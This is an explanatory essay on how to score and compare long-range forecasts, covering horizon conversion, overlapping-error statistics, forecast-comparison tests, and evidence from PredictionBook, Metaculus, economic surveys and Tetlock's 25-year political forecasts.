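Consensus Economics also asks for quarterly forecasts, so Knüppel and Vladu could check both approximations against actual four-quarter forecasts for 12 countries and the euro area. On average, the best weights reduced the squared error to 42 per cent of its size under the usual weights for inflation, and to 38 per cent for growth. The gain was largest in June and almost nil in December, when the two sets of weights are nearly the same. The right weights depend on how a survey defines its annual figures, so a researcher can't simply copy this table for another survey. Knüppel and Vladu's replication files (2024) include code for calculating weights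 for other surveys.

Distributions are harder to convert than single numbers. Suppose the October forecaster's distribution for this year has a mean of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the one for next year has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Mixing them with weights of one quarter and three quarters gives a mean of 3.5, as expected, but a standard deviation of 1.25. The mixture is wider than either distribution because their means are far apart, and this extra width does not reflect the forecaster's uncertainty about the next twelve months.

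Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan, in *From Fixed-Event to Fixed-Horizon Density Forecasts*, therefore choose the weights by calibration instead of counting months. For each past outcome, they calculate the probability that the mixture gave to that value or anything lower. If the mixture is well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of outcomes fall below its 10 per cent point and half fall below its median. They choose the weights that bring the probabilities closest to an even spread. With data from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the method's forecasts were competitive with statistical models and with ranges based on past errors. However, the method needs a history of outcomes, and good calibration in the past doesn't guarantee it in the future.

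### Converting probabilities

The equivalent problem for probabilities is to change the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance of happening within four years, and an evaluator wants to compare this with other people's five-year forecasts. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of getting through each year without the event is always the same. The chance of getting through four years is 0.7, so the chance for one year is 0.7^(1/4) and for five years 0.7^(5/4) = 0.64. The five-year probability is therefore 36 per cent. In general,

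p_H = 1 − (1 − p_h)^(H/h),

where p_h is the stated probability for h years and p_H is the converted probability for H years. The same forecast implies 8.5 per cent within one year and 59 per cent within ten. Multiplying 30 per cent by the ratio of the horizons would give 75 per cent for ten years, and more than 100 per cent for fourteen.

A constant hazard rate is plausible for events that can happen at any time with little warning, such as a major earthquake on a given fault, but the assumption fails in several common situations.

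- **The event has a scheduled date.** If a referendum in two years is the only chance for a law to pass, 30 per cent within four years is also 30 per cent within five, and the chance within one year is zero.
- **The event needs preparation.** A bridge that will take at least three more years to build can't open next year. The hazard rate then rises sharply as the work nears completion.
- **The forecaster doubts that the event can happen at all.** Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it is impossible, and otherwise the hazard rate is constant. A forecast of 30 per cent within four years then implies 34 per cent within five and only 45 per cent within ten. Each year without the event makes it more likely that the event is impossible, so the average hazard rate falls.
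- **The event is a growing quantity reaching a threshold.** At the end of 2020, the wind-power forecaster predicted 46 gigawatts for the end of 2024 and gave a 30 per cent chance of at least 50. The forecasts were rising by 5 gigawatts a year, so the median for the end of 2025 would be about 51. The probability of at least 50 by then would be over 50 per cent, not 36.

Two stated probabilities are much better than one for converting a forecast to a common horizon. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 per cent within four years and 50 per cent within eight. Extending the first forecast alone at a constant hazard rate gives 12 per cent within five years. Using both, and assuming a constant hazard rate only between the fourth and eighth years, the chance of no event within five years is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9)^(1/4) = 0.78, so the chance of the event is 22 per cent. An evaluator who can choose the common horizon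 should pick one between the horizons for which forecasters gave probabilities.

A bad conversion penalizes forecasters for a probability they never stated. It raises the expected Brier score by the squared difference between the converted probability and the one the forecaster believed. For the forecaster who thinks the event may be impossible, this adds 0.0004 at five years and 0.02 at ten. Even a short extension can add this much when a quantity is close to its threshold. In the wind-power case, extending the deadline by one year adds about 0.02.

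## How much evidence does a long-horizon record contain?

One forecaster may beat another by luck, even after an evaluator corrects for horizon. Luck usually matters less as the number of forecasts grows. But long-range forecasts issued every year span many of the same years, so they are not separate tests of the forecaster.

### Twenty-one errors from thirty years

Suppose a forecaster issues a ten-year forecast every January from 1996 to 2016. By January 2026 all 21 have come due. The forecasts of 1996 and 1997 both span the nine years from January 1997 to January 2006, so a shock in any of those years affects both errors. The record contains only three ten-year windows that don't overlap: 1996 to 2006, 2006 to 2016 and 2016 to 2026.

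If the quantity follows a random walk, each ten-year error has a variance of 10s². Two forecasts made j years apart share 10 − j yearly shocks, so the covariance of their errors is (10 − j)s² and the correlation is 1 − j/10. Forecasts made ten or more years apart share no shocks.

The variance of the average error is the sum of all these variances and covariances, divided by 21². There are 20 pairs of errors one year apart, 19 pairs two years apart, and so on. In multiples of the variance of a single error, the result is

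[21 + 2 × (20 × 0.9 + 19 × 0.8 + … + 12 × 0.1)]/21² = (21 + 156)/441 = 0.40.

The average of n independent errors would have a variance of 1/n, so a variance of 0.40 means that the 21 forecasts measure the forecaster's average error about as well as 2.5 independent ones. The three separate windows alone would measure it better, because the average of all 21 errors puts too much weight on the middle of the period. The shock of 2010, for example, enters ten errors, while the shock of 1996 enters only one.

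Overlapping forecasts are slightly more useful for estimating the mean squared error. If the shocks are normally distributed, squared errors j years apart have a correlation of (1 − j/10)², and by the same calculation the record is equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasts. The estimate would still typically miss the true mean squared error by about 75 per cent.

| Years since the first forecast | Ten-year errors | Separate ten-year windows | Equivalent independent forecasts (average error) | One-year errors |
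|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 11 | 2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| 30 | 21 | 3 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 50 | 41 | 5 | 4.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 91 | 10 | 9.4 | 100 |

Forecasting more often doesn't help. Monthly forecasts from January 1996 to January 2016 would produce 241 errors instead of 21, but their average would still be only as informative as the average of 2.4 independent forecasts.

### Comparing two forecasters

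Economists usually compare two forecasters with the Diebold–Mariano test, which dates from *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) explains it with two sets of inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, whose mean squared errors are 1.80 and 1.92. One set would have a lower error in any sample, even if both were equally good in the long run, so the test checks whether the gap is too large to be luck.

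For each target, the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄/√(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_{h−1}).

Here d̄ is the average difference over n forecasts, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ_j is the covariance between differences j periods apart. The covariances correct for overlap. They stop at h − 1 because the errors of optimal forecasts made h or more periods apart share no shocks. In a large sample, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

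The test needs only the errors, so it works for surveys and expert judgement as well as for models. It assumes only that the differences are stationary, meaning that their mean and variance stay constant and the covariance between any two depends only on how far apart they are in time.

The commodity price from earlier, with a typical yearly shock of 5 dollars, shows how much the correction matters. One forecaster always predicts today's price. The other expects a rise of 2 dollars a year that never comes, so this forecaster's ten-year forecasts are 20 dollars too high. Their mean squared errors are 250 and 650. If e is the first forecaster's error, the difference in squared error is

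(e − 20)² − e² = 400 − 40e.

This difference depends on e, so it has the same correlations as the errors. Its standard deviation is 632. Because the forecasts overlap, the standard error is 401 and the statistic is about 1. If the 21 forecasts were independent, the standard error would be 632/√21 = 138 and the statistic would be about 2.9, which would look conclusive. After 30 years, an evaluator would have only about a one in six chance of a significant result, although one forecaster's mean squared error is 2.6 times the other's. The expected statistic would reach 2 only after about a century of forecasts.

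Ignoring the overlap can also make one forecaster look better than another when they are equally good. If one is always 10 dollars too high and the other always 10 dollars too low, neither is better in the long run. But if we treated their 21 forecasts as independent in a test, we would about half the time conclude that one forecaster was better.

### Negative variances

In practice the evaluator has to estimate V from the record, which for these forecasts means estimating a variance and nine covariances from 21 numbers. The estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance and leaves the test without a standard error. This can happen because estimated covariances measured around the sample average exactly cancel the variance when the sum includes every possible lag. When h is large relative to n, the sum includes many of the lags, so it can easily be negative.

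Diebold and Mariano expected negative variance estimates to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated 10,000 records for each combination of sample size and horizon. With a horizon of six periods, the estimate was negative about 20 per cent of the time for 16 observations and over 40 per cent of the time for 8. When the errors were strongly correlated, these figures fell to 12 and 37 per cent. In simulations that imitated a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts and a horizon of 12 quarters, about a third of the estimates were negative.

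Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero. The test statistic is then infinite, so the test always rejects the hypothesis that the two forecasters are equally good. With 8 forecasts and a horizon of six, this procedure rejected that hypothesis more than 45 per cent of the time when it was true, instead of the intended 10 per cent.

Harvey and colleagues recommend a version of the test that Coroneo and Iacone proposed in 2016. It estimates V by averaging the strengths of the slowest waves in the differences, those that complete one cycle over the whole record, two cycles, and so on up to a small number m. These strengths are squares, so the estimate can't be negative. Using so few waves raises the threshold for significance. For 21 forecasts, the recommended m is 2, and the 5 per cent threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.78. With 16 or more forecasts, the test wrongly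 rejected equal accuracy no more than about 12 per cent of the time, close to the intended 10. A simpler but less powerful option is to keep the usual test, with a small-sample correction, and draw no conclusion when the estimate of V is negative.

Neither option helps if the differences drift for long periods. Coroneo and Iacone (2025) show in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that the test loses power as the correlation between differences grows. Beyond some point it can't detect real differences at all, yet it often produces false positives. Comparisons with naive benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because the benchmarks' errors can persist for years. When applied to euro-area inflation, the test found no significant advantage for a simple statistical model over a constant forecast of 2 per cent, even at short horizons where the constant forecast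 was less accurate. It may therefore be harder to show that a good forecaster is better than a poor benchmark than to show that they are better than a nearly equal rival.

### Testing several horizons together

If an evaluator runs a separate Diebold–Mariano test at each of 20 or more horizons, the better forecaster will probably lose at some horizon by chance. *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2019) replaces the separate tests with two joint ones.

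The first tests whether a forecaster is better at *every* horizon, using the smallest of the Diebold–Mariano statistics. The second tests whether the forecaster is better *on average*, so gains at some horizons can outweigh a loss at another. It applies the Diebold–Mariano test to a weighted average of the differences, and the evaluator has to choose the weights. A forecaster who is slightly worse one year ahead and much better at five and ten years can be better on average but not at every horizon.

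Quaedvlieg finds the threshold for each test by resampling the record in blocks of consecutive periods, which keeps neighbouring errors together. The threshold for the first test can be below zero, because the smallest of many statistics will often be negative even for a forecaster who is truly better at every horizon. A small loss at one horizon therefore doesn't rule out that the forecaster is better at all of them.

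He applied the tests to two ways of forecasting 170 monthly US economic series from 2 to 24 months ahead. An *iterated* forecast predicts one month ahead, treats the prediction as data, and repeats. A *direct* forecast uses a separate model for each horizon. In one comparison, testing each horizon separately favoured iterated forecasts for almost half the series at 19 months but only about 30 per cent at 20 months, a change too abrupt to reflect real skill. Averaged over all 23 horizons, iterated forecasts were significantly better for 50 to 70 per cent of series, depending on the models. They were better at every horizon for about 20 per cent.

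These series had about 510 months of data each, far more than any record of ten-year forecasts. Adding horizons can't make up for a short record, because the same shocks also affect errors at different horizons. Quaedvlieg sees the joint tests mainly as protection against chance results at single horizons. In his simulations, adding horizons even reduced the power of the test for whether one forecast is better at every horizon, when the differences became noisier at longer horizons but no larger on average.

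### Economic forecasts over 10, 25 and 50 years

Very long histories can provide more separate windows. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) uses 136 annual series, most starting in the 1870s. The series cover ten variables, including growth, inflation and interest rates, each for 7 to 18 countries. Six statistical models forecast the average value of each series over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The first forecasts used 48 years of data, and Lunsford and West then moved the origin forward a year at a time.

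Each model gave a range that should contain 68 per cent of outcomes. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of outcomes that fell within the range for the median series. Mean-reverting variables include growth and inflation, and persistent ones include interest rates and real exchange rates.

| Model | Mean-reverting: 10, 25, 50 years | Persistent: 10, 25, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
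| Past average, with independent yearly values | 50, 42, 27 | 13, 9, 4 |
| Each value depends on the one before | 70, 66, 54 | 55, 40, 31 |
| Flexible model of slow movements | 73, 67, 58 | 56, 39, 33 |
| Random walk | 95, 98, 100 | 70, 72, 78 |

Lunsford and West conclude that, at 10 and 25 years, the second and third models are reasonably well calibrated for mean-reverting variables, and the random walk is for persistent ones. They found no well-calibrated model at 50 years. The random walk's results for persistent variables had a seemingly acceptable median of 78 per cent but varied widely, with a quarter at 44 per cent or less and another quarter at 89 per cent or more.

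Wide ranges can also contain most outcomes without being useful. For mean-reverting variables forecast ten years ahead, the random walk's ranges were typically 6.6 times as wide as those based on the past average. The random walk's ranges also did about three times as badly on a score like the one Krüger and Plett used for their ranges.

Even 150 years of data contain few long windows that don't overlap. For economic growth, each country has 93 ten-year forecasts, but at most ten of them cover separate periods. At 25 years, at most four of the 78 forecasts do, and at 50 years, only two of the 53. Lunsford and West therefore chose 68 per cent ranges, because testing a 95 per cent range requires enough data to observe rare misses.

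With only ten independent windows, a perfectly calibrated model's intervals would contain between about 58 and 78 per cent of outcomes in half of all series. The second model's results for mean-reverting variables were about as spread out, from 61 to 80 per cent, so luck alone could explain why it did better on some series than others. The 136 series are not independent, because the same wars and depressions affected many of the countries. Lunsford and West also used today's revised data and sorted the variables into the two groups using estimates from the whole period, neither of which a forecaster in 1919 would have had.

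### One outcome or a long wait

A shrinking-horizon record accumulates forecasts quickly, but they all share one outcome. Suppose someone forecasts the same event every month for four years, giving it a 90 per cent chance each time when the true chance is always 50 per cent. All 48 forecasts get a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happens at the end, and 0.81 if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore has a 50 per cent chance of a near-perfect score, however many times they forecast the event.

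Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. For a random walk, the errors of forecasts made ten and nine years before the same target date have a correlation of 0.95. Only the revisions between forecasts cover separate years, so a single target provides more evidence about how a forecaster responds to news than about long-range accuracy.

A fixed-horizon record adds a new outcome with each target, but the evaluator has to wait the full horizon for each one. A ten-year record that starts in 2026 can't be scored until 2036. Three ten-year windows that don't overlap take thirty years, and by then the forecaster may have retired or changed methods. Starting shrinking-horizon records for many targets with staggered dates avoids some of the wait, because the short-range forecasts come due first, but evidence about ten-year forecasts still takes ten years to arrive.

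### Many questions on one technology

Asking more questions at each origin adds evidence without waiting longer only if the forecasts can go wrong separately. Twenty questions about solar power in 2035 might cover module prices, factory output and installations in 18 countries. A silicon shortage could make most of those forecasts wrong at once.

If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average of n errors is worth

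n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 20 solar questions are worth 3.0. A hundred questions would be worth 3.3, and no number could be worth more than 1/r, which is also about 3.3. Twenty questions spread evenly over five unrelated technologies would be worth 10.5, if the correlation were 0.3 within each technology and zero between them.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions can remove some of the shared luck. Diebold points out that a shock adding the same amount to both scores disappears from the difference between them. But some shocks affect the two scores differently. In the commodity example, an unexpected price rise helps the forecaster who always predicts too much and hurts the other. Similarly, someone who is more optimistic than a rival about solar power will probably win on most of the 20 questions if the technology does well and lose on most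 if it doesn't. An evaluator should therefore treat such a group of questions as closer to one test than to 20.

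## What do existing records show about accuracy and horizon?

On the forecasting site PredictionBook, forecasts made more than five years before a question resolved have better average scores than forecasts made less than a year before. This is puzzling because errors should grow with the horizon, at least until they level off.

PredictionBook opened in 2008 and lets anyone post a question, forecast it and judge the outcome. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published Charles Dillon's analysis of 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people on 14,033 questions. In the table, the "expected" score is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. The forecasts would earn this Brier score if they were perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given a 20 per cent chance happened 20 per cent of the time.

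| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

From the first row to the last, the actual score falls by 0.022 and the expected score by 0.020. People gave more extreme probabilities on distant questions, and these were about as well calibrated as their short-range forecasts. Experience doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the mix of forecasts from beginners and frequent forecasters was similar at every distance.

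On Metaculus, which has stricter rules for writing and resolving questions, forecasts do get worse with distance, but only slightly. For 798 of its yes-or-no questions, Rethink Priorities found that the crowd's forecasts scored 0.151 when made less than a year ahead, and 0.167 and 0.169 in two groups made further ahead (lower is better). The table and the text of the analysis give different date ranges for those two groups.

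### Within a question and across questions

An earlier analysis of the same two sites, with about 45,000 data points from each, made three separate comparisons.

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | Slightly worse with distance | Slightly better with distance |
| Questions that took longer to resolve against quicker ones | No clear difference | Better with distance |
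| Earlier against later forecasts of the same question | Worse with distance | Worse with distance |

The last row uses shrinking-horizon records, and forecasts on both sites improve as the date approaches. For PredictionBook, this result appeared only after the analysis dropped questions with fewer than ten forecasts, an arbitrary threshold. Another method avoids the threshold by subtracting each question's average score from the score of every forecast on it. With this method, distant forecasts score worse on both sites, though the effect is very small.

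Metaculus's own track record shows a clearer improvement. For questions resolved by mid-March 2023, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.126 over the questions' lifetimes and 0.092 at resolution.

The first row is based on tiny correlations between distance and Brier score, about +0.02 for Metaculus and −0.02 for PredictionBook. The first version of the analysis found a correlation of −0.2 for Metaculus, which would mean that distant forecasts were clearly better. It sorted the forecasts into groups by distance, averaged the scores in each group and correlated the averages. This method gives every group equal weight, including long-range groups with very few forecasts, and hides the variation within each group. With only two groups, the correlation would almost always be exactly +1 or −1, regardless of the forecasts.

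The Metaculus data also contain much less evidence than 45,000 separate forecasts would. Each data point is the crowd's median at one moment, and one new forecast barely moves it. The site supplied at most 101 points per question, and the set came from only 557 questions. A later check with the individual forecasts gave broadly similar results.

### Why distant questions can look easier

People ask different kinds of questions about the distant future, and some kinds are much easier than others. Suppose a site has 200 forecasts, half made one year ahead and half five years ahead. Some are about close elections, and the rest are about whether a country's borders will change.

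| Kind of question | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Close elections | 0.20 (80 forecasts) | 0.24 (20 forecasts) |
| Border changes | 0.05 (20 forecasts) | 0.08 (80 forecasts) |
| All questions | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Forecasts of both kinds are less accurate at five years than at one, but the overall average improves because most of the five-year forecasts are about borders, which rarely change. If each kind made up half the forecasts at both horizons, the averages would be 0.125 at one year and 0.16 at five. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Rethink Priorities considers it a very plausible explanation of the PredictionBook scores.

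The way analysts measure a forecast's horizon can produce the same reversal even when all the questions are of one kind. Rethink Priorities measured the time from each forecast to the question's resolution, but a question about whether something will happen *by* a deadline can resolve early only if the event happens.

In the earlier example, questions have a ten-year deadline and a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, and a perfect forecaster gives each one 39 per cent at the start. The questions that resolve within five years all resolve yes, so the opening forecasts on them have an average Brier score of 0.37. Of the questions still open after five years, only 22 per cent will resolve yes, and the opening forecasts on them have an average score of 0.20. Grouping forecasts by the actual time to resolution therefore makes those made more than five years ahead look much more accurate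 than the others, and also much too high, even though the forecaster correctly gave 39 per cent every time. Measuring the horizon to the planned deadline would avoid this.

This may partly explain why, on both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and why the gap was larger for questions that took longer to resolve. Rethink Priorities fitted a simple correction to the records of PredictionBook users with at least 25 forecasts. The correction lowers a 50 per cent forecast to 45 per cent for questions that resolved within a year, and to 32 per cent for those that took more than five years. Dillon suggests that people may neglect base rates when a distant event sounds plausible, but he advises against taking the exact corrections seriously.

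### How few cases there are

Only 3 per cent of the PredictionBook forecasts had a horizon of more than five years. Just 76 users made 68 per cent of all the forecasts on the site.

Metaculus has even less long-range data. In 2023, it had only eight questions with scorable forecasts from five years before resolution. The site started in 2015, so its first ten-year forecasts could not come due until 2025, and in 2026 no forecast that has come due can have a horizon much longer than eleven years.

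With so little data, estimates of how far ahead people can forecast depend almost entirely on the curve an analyst chooses. The earlier analysis of the two sites used two curves that fitted the data almost equally well. Both rise towards 0.25, the score for always saying 50 per cent. One curve reaches 0.24 at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. The other reaches it at 75 days for Metaculus and less than one day for PredictionBook.

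The forecasts are not independent either. Rethink Priorities expects the pandemic to have affected many forecasts made in 2015, on a range of topics.

### When economic forecasts stop being useful

Economic surveys ask about the same variables at every horizon, which avoids the problem of changing questions and produces a separate fixed-horizon record for each horizon. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) used such records to find the longest horizon at which forecasts are still informative.

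Breitung and Knüppel call a forecast informative if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the outcome, which means that it is more accurate than simply predicting the long-run average. They test the shortest horizon first and move to longer ones until a test can no longer show that the forecasts are informative. They use the last horizon that passed as their estimate of how far ahead forecasts are informative.

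One test compares the mean squared error with the variance, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. Biased forecasts can pass the second test more easily. For example, forecasts that are always 2 points too high could fail the first test and pass the second.

The forecasts came from Consensus Economics and covered the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead. Breitung and Knüppel used the average forecast for each economy, with at most 79 quarters of data from 1996 to 2016. The table gives the median limit in quarters, with the range across economies in brackets. A limit of zero means that only the estimate for the current quarter was informative, and −1 means that even that estimate was uninformative.

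| Variable | Test of errors | Test of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over one quarter | 1.5 (1 to 3) | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Inflation over four quarters | 3 (2 to 5) | 3 (3 to 4) |
| Growth in private consumption over one quarter | 0.5 (−1 to 3) | 3 (0 to 5) |
| Change in the three-month interest rate | 2 (0 to 3) | 2 (0 to 6) |

Inflation seems to be predictable further ahead than growth, but much of the difference comes from how the two are measured. Inflation over the four quarters that end two quarters from now includes last quarter's price rise, which forecasters already know. Someone who used that figure and assumed average inflation for the other three quarters would beat a forecast of the long-run average. Forecasters also know some of the current quarter's prices, so they need very little foresight to reach a limit of three quarters. For the same reason, studies that measure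 GDP growth over a whole year find longer limits than studies of quarterly growth.

In 2016 the longer-range forecasts of US inflation settled at about 2.3 per cent, almost exactly the average for the period that Breitung and Knüppel studied. Such forecasts are uninformative, but they may be the best anyone can make for a series that returns quickly to its mean.

The limit also depends on what governments announce. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods with large changes to value-added tax in Japan and the United Kingdom, because forecasters knew about the changes long in advance. With those periods included, forecasts of Japanese inflation and of consumption in both countries were informative at all six quarters.

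The tests can easily miss weak predictability. In one simulation, the forecasts were slightly informative at least four quarters ahead, but the tests detected this in only 1 to 3 per cent of samples and most often put the limit at one quarter. The results therefore show how far ahead economists' forecasts were clearly useful, but a small advantage may last longer.

### Old forecasts that are hard to score

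Forecasts of more than ten years are common, but few are suitable for scoring. Luke Muehlhauser looked for usable records for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that relies on such forecasts in its own decisions. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that we can learn little from past exercises about how accurate long-range forecasts are.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they would have to be. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true number, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

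Even a clear forecast with a known outcome may be weak evidence. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and someone who got half their predictions right would be well calibrated at 50 per cent confidence but overconfident at 90. There is usually no benchmark to show whether the questions were easy. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody involved in the best-known exercises ever went back to check the forecasts.

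He commissioned a new study from researchers who had already evaluated a large collection of old forecasts, but its results had many of the same problems. For example, he was not convinced by its model of how well random guesses would have done.

The best evidence available to Muehlhauser came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* project, which collected precise probabilities from political experts. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined towards chance over five years, but by less than he had expected, since people often cite the project as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance by then. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

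### Political forecasts over 25 years

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored those 25-year forecasts, along with 5- and 10-year forecasts, all from 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat other forecasters on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each listed country would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with at least one test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues counted participants who said a topic was a large part of their professional work as specialists in it, which gave 15 specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

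The table shows average Brier scores. The benchmark is a constant forecast equal to the true frequency of events at that horizon. Like Brier's constant forecast of rain, it relies on hindsight.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Benchmark | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
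| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with the forecast horizon on both topics, about two and a half times as fast for borders. But the benchmark's errors grew too, because more events happen in 25 years than in five and rare events are easier to score well on. Skill scores, which account for this, did not fall steadily as the horizon grew. For the nuclear specialists, skill was about zero at five years, 0.67 at ten and 0.5 at 25. On borders, skill for both groups was roughly a third at five and ten years, but only 0.12 at 25. These figures are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

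The nuclear specialists' advantage came mostly from distinguishing countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers from those that would not. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the cases where a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9 per cent to the others. Non-specialists gave 52 and 13 per cent. On border changes, the specialists did slightly worse than the non-specialists, averaging 37 and 14 per cent against 41 and 14.

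The same people forecast all three horizons, so the study's data can also be used to test methods for converting a probability from one horizon to another. Tetlock and colleagues calculated what each five-year forecast would imply for 10 and 25 years at a constant hazard rate. The forecasters' own answers differed from the converted ones by 8 percentage points on average. People whose five-year forecast was 10 per cent or more usually raised it for longer horizons by less than a constant rate implies. An evaluator who had only the five-year forecasts and converted them this way would therefore have overstated many people's 25-year forecasts.

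### Three countries and no nuclear war

The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers during the period. Across both groups and all three horizons, ten of the 126 combinations of country and horizon count as events, and Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five of those ten. The difference between specialists and non-specialists is highly significant in a test that treats the 126 combinations as separate cases, but they provide far fewer than 126 independent pieces of evidence.

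Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Long-range questions were a sideline in the original project, and participants judged about one country a minute. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and had to round very small risks down to zero, so 65 per cent of answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a chance of success. Good results on these topics don't imply that anyone could forecast elections or recessions 25 years ahead.

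The forecasts were also rescored against events that didn't happen, to test how much the results depended on the course of history. If Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been slightly larger.

In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and non-specialists put it at 13 per cent. No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists had the better average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had happened in the first ten years, the scores would have been 0.85 and 0.73, and the non-specialists would have scored better. The two groups nearly agreed on the risk over 50 and 100 years, at about 30 and 40 per cent respectively. Those periods end in 2047 and 2097.

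## How should a forecast of when an event will happen be scored?

Someone who says every year that an event is twenty years away seems to be learning nothing, but the claim can be right every time. Suppose the event has a constant hazard rate of 3.47 per cent a year. The probability that it still hasn't happened after t years is

S(t) = e^(−0.0347t) = 2^(−t/20),

which is one half at twenty years. If ten years pass without the event, the hazard rate for the years ahead is the same as before, so the median wait is still twenty years. Radioactive atoms behave this way. An atom with a half-life of twenty years has an even chance of lasting another twenty, however old it is.

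Now suppose the forecaster repeats the claim every year for sixty years and the event never happens. The twenty-year periods for the 41 claims made from year 0 to year 40 have all ended without the event. Because these periods overlap, this result is far more likely than 41 independent coin tosses all landing tails. Sixty years contain only three separate twenty-year periods, and under the forecaster's own model the chance of sixty years without the event is 2^(−60/20), or 1 in 8.

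Even that overstates the evidence if we chose the technology because it has not arrived yet. Of 100 technologies with this hazard rate, 12 or 13 would still not have arrived after sixty years, and those are the ones people would joke about. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls that the joke about fusion power always being 30 years away was once also told about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

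### What would count against the forecaster

A longer wait would count against the forecaster, but slowly. If the forecast were right, the chance of a hundred years passing without the event would be 1 in 32. Failed forecasts on several subjects would count against the forecaster faster. If the forecaster had correctly said "twenty years" about each of four unrelated technologies, the chance that all four would still be missing after sixty years would be 1 in 4,096.

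How a forecast should be scored also depends on the forecaster's reasons. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress by "insight", such as the proof of a famous conjecture. A constant hazard rate suits an insight that could come at any time, but not grind. Someone who expects a reactor in twenty years because twenty years of building remain should say "ten years" a decade later, and if they still say "twenty", the schedule was wrong.

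A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard rate should also lower it as the years pass, because a long wait is more likely if the rate is low. Davidson built a model of this kind for Open Philanthropy to estimate when AI might match human abilities. In his preferred version, if the chance in the first year is 1/X, the chance within X years is about 50 per cent. One formula with this property is

S(n) = (X − 1)/(X − 1 + n),

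where n is the number of years without the event. With X = 21, the median wait starts at 20 years and grows by a year for every year that passes, so after sixty years it is 80. This forecaster gave sixty event-free years a chance of 1 in 4, only twice the chance that the constant hazard rate gave. Sixty years of waiting therefore barely favour one model over the other. But anyone who still says "twenty years" must have been sure of the hazard rate from the start, or have seen enough progress to make up for the wait.

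When the forecaster has no idea of the time scale, the median wait is roughly the time that has already passed. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of a geyser whose sign says it last erupted ten minutes ago. With no other information, the median forecast for the next eruption is ten minutes from now. Turchi remembers fusion reactors being forecast as 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, and 30 years away when it was 30 years old.

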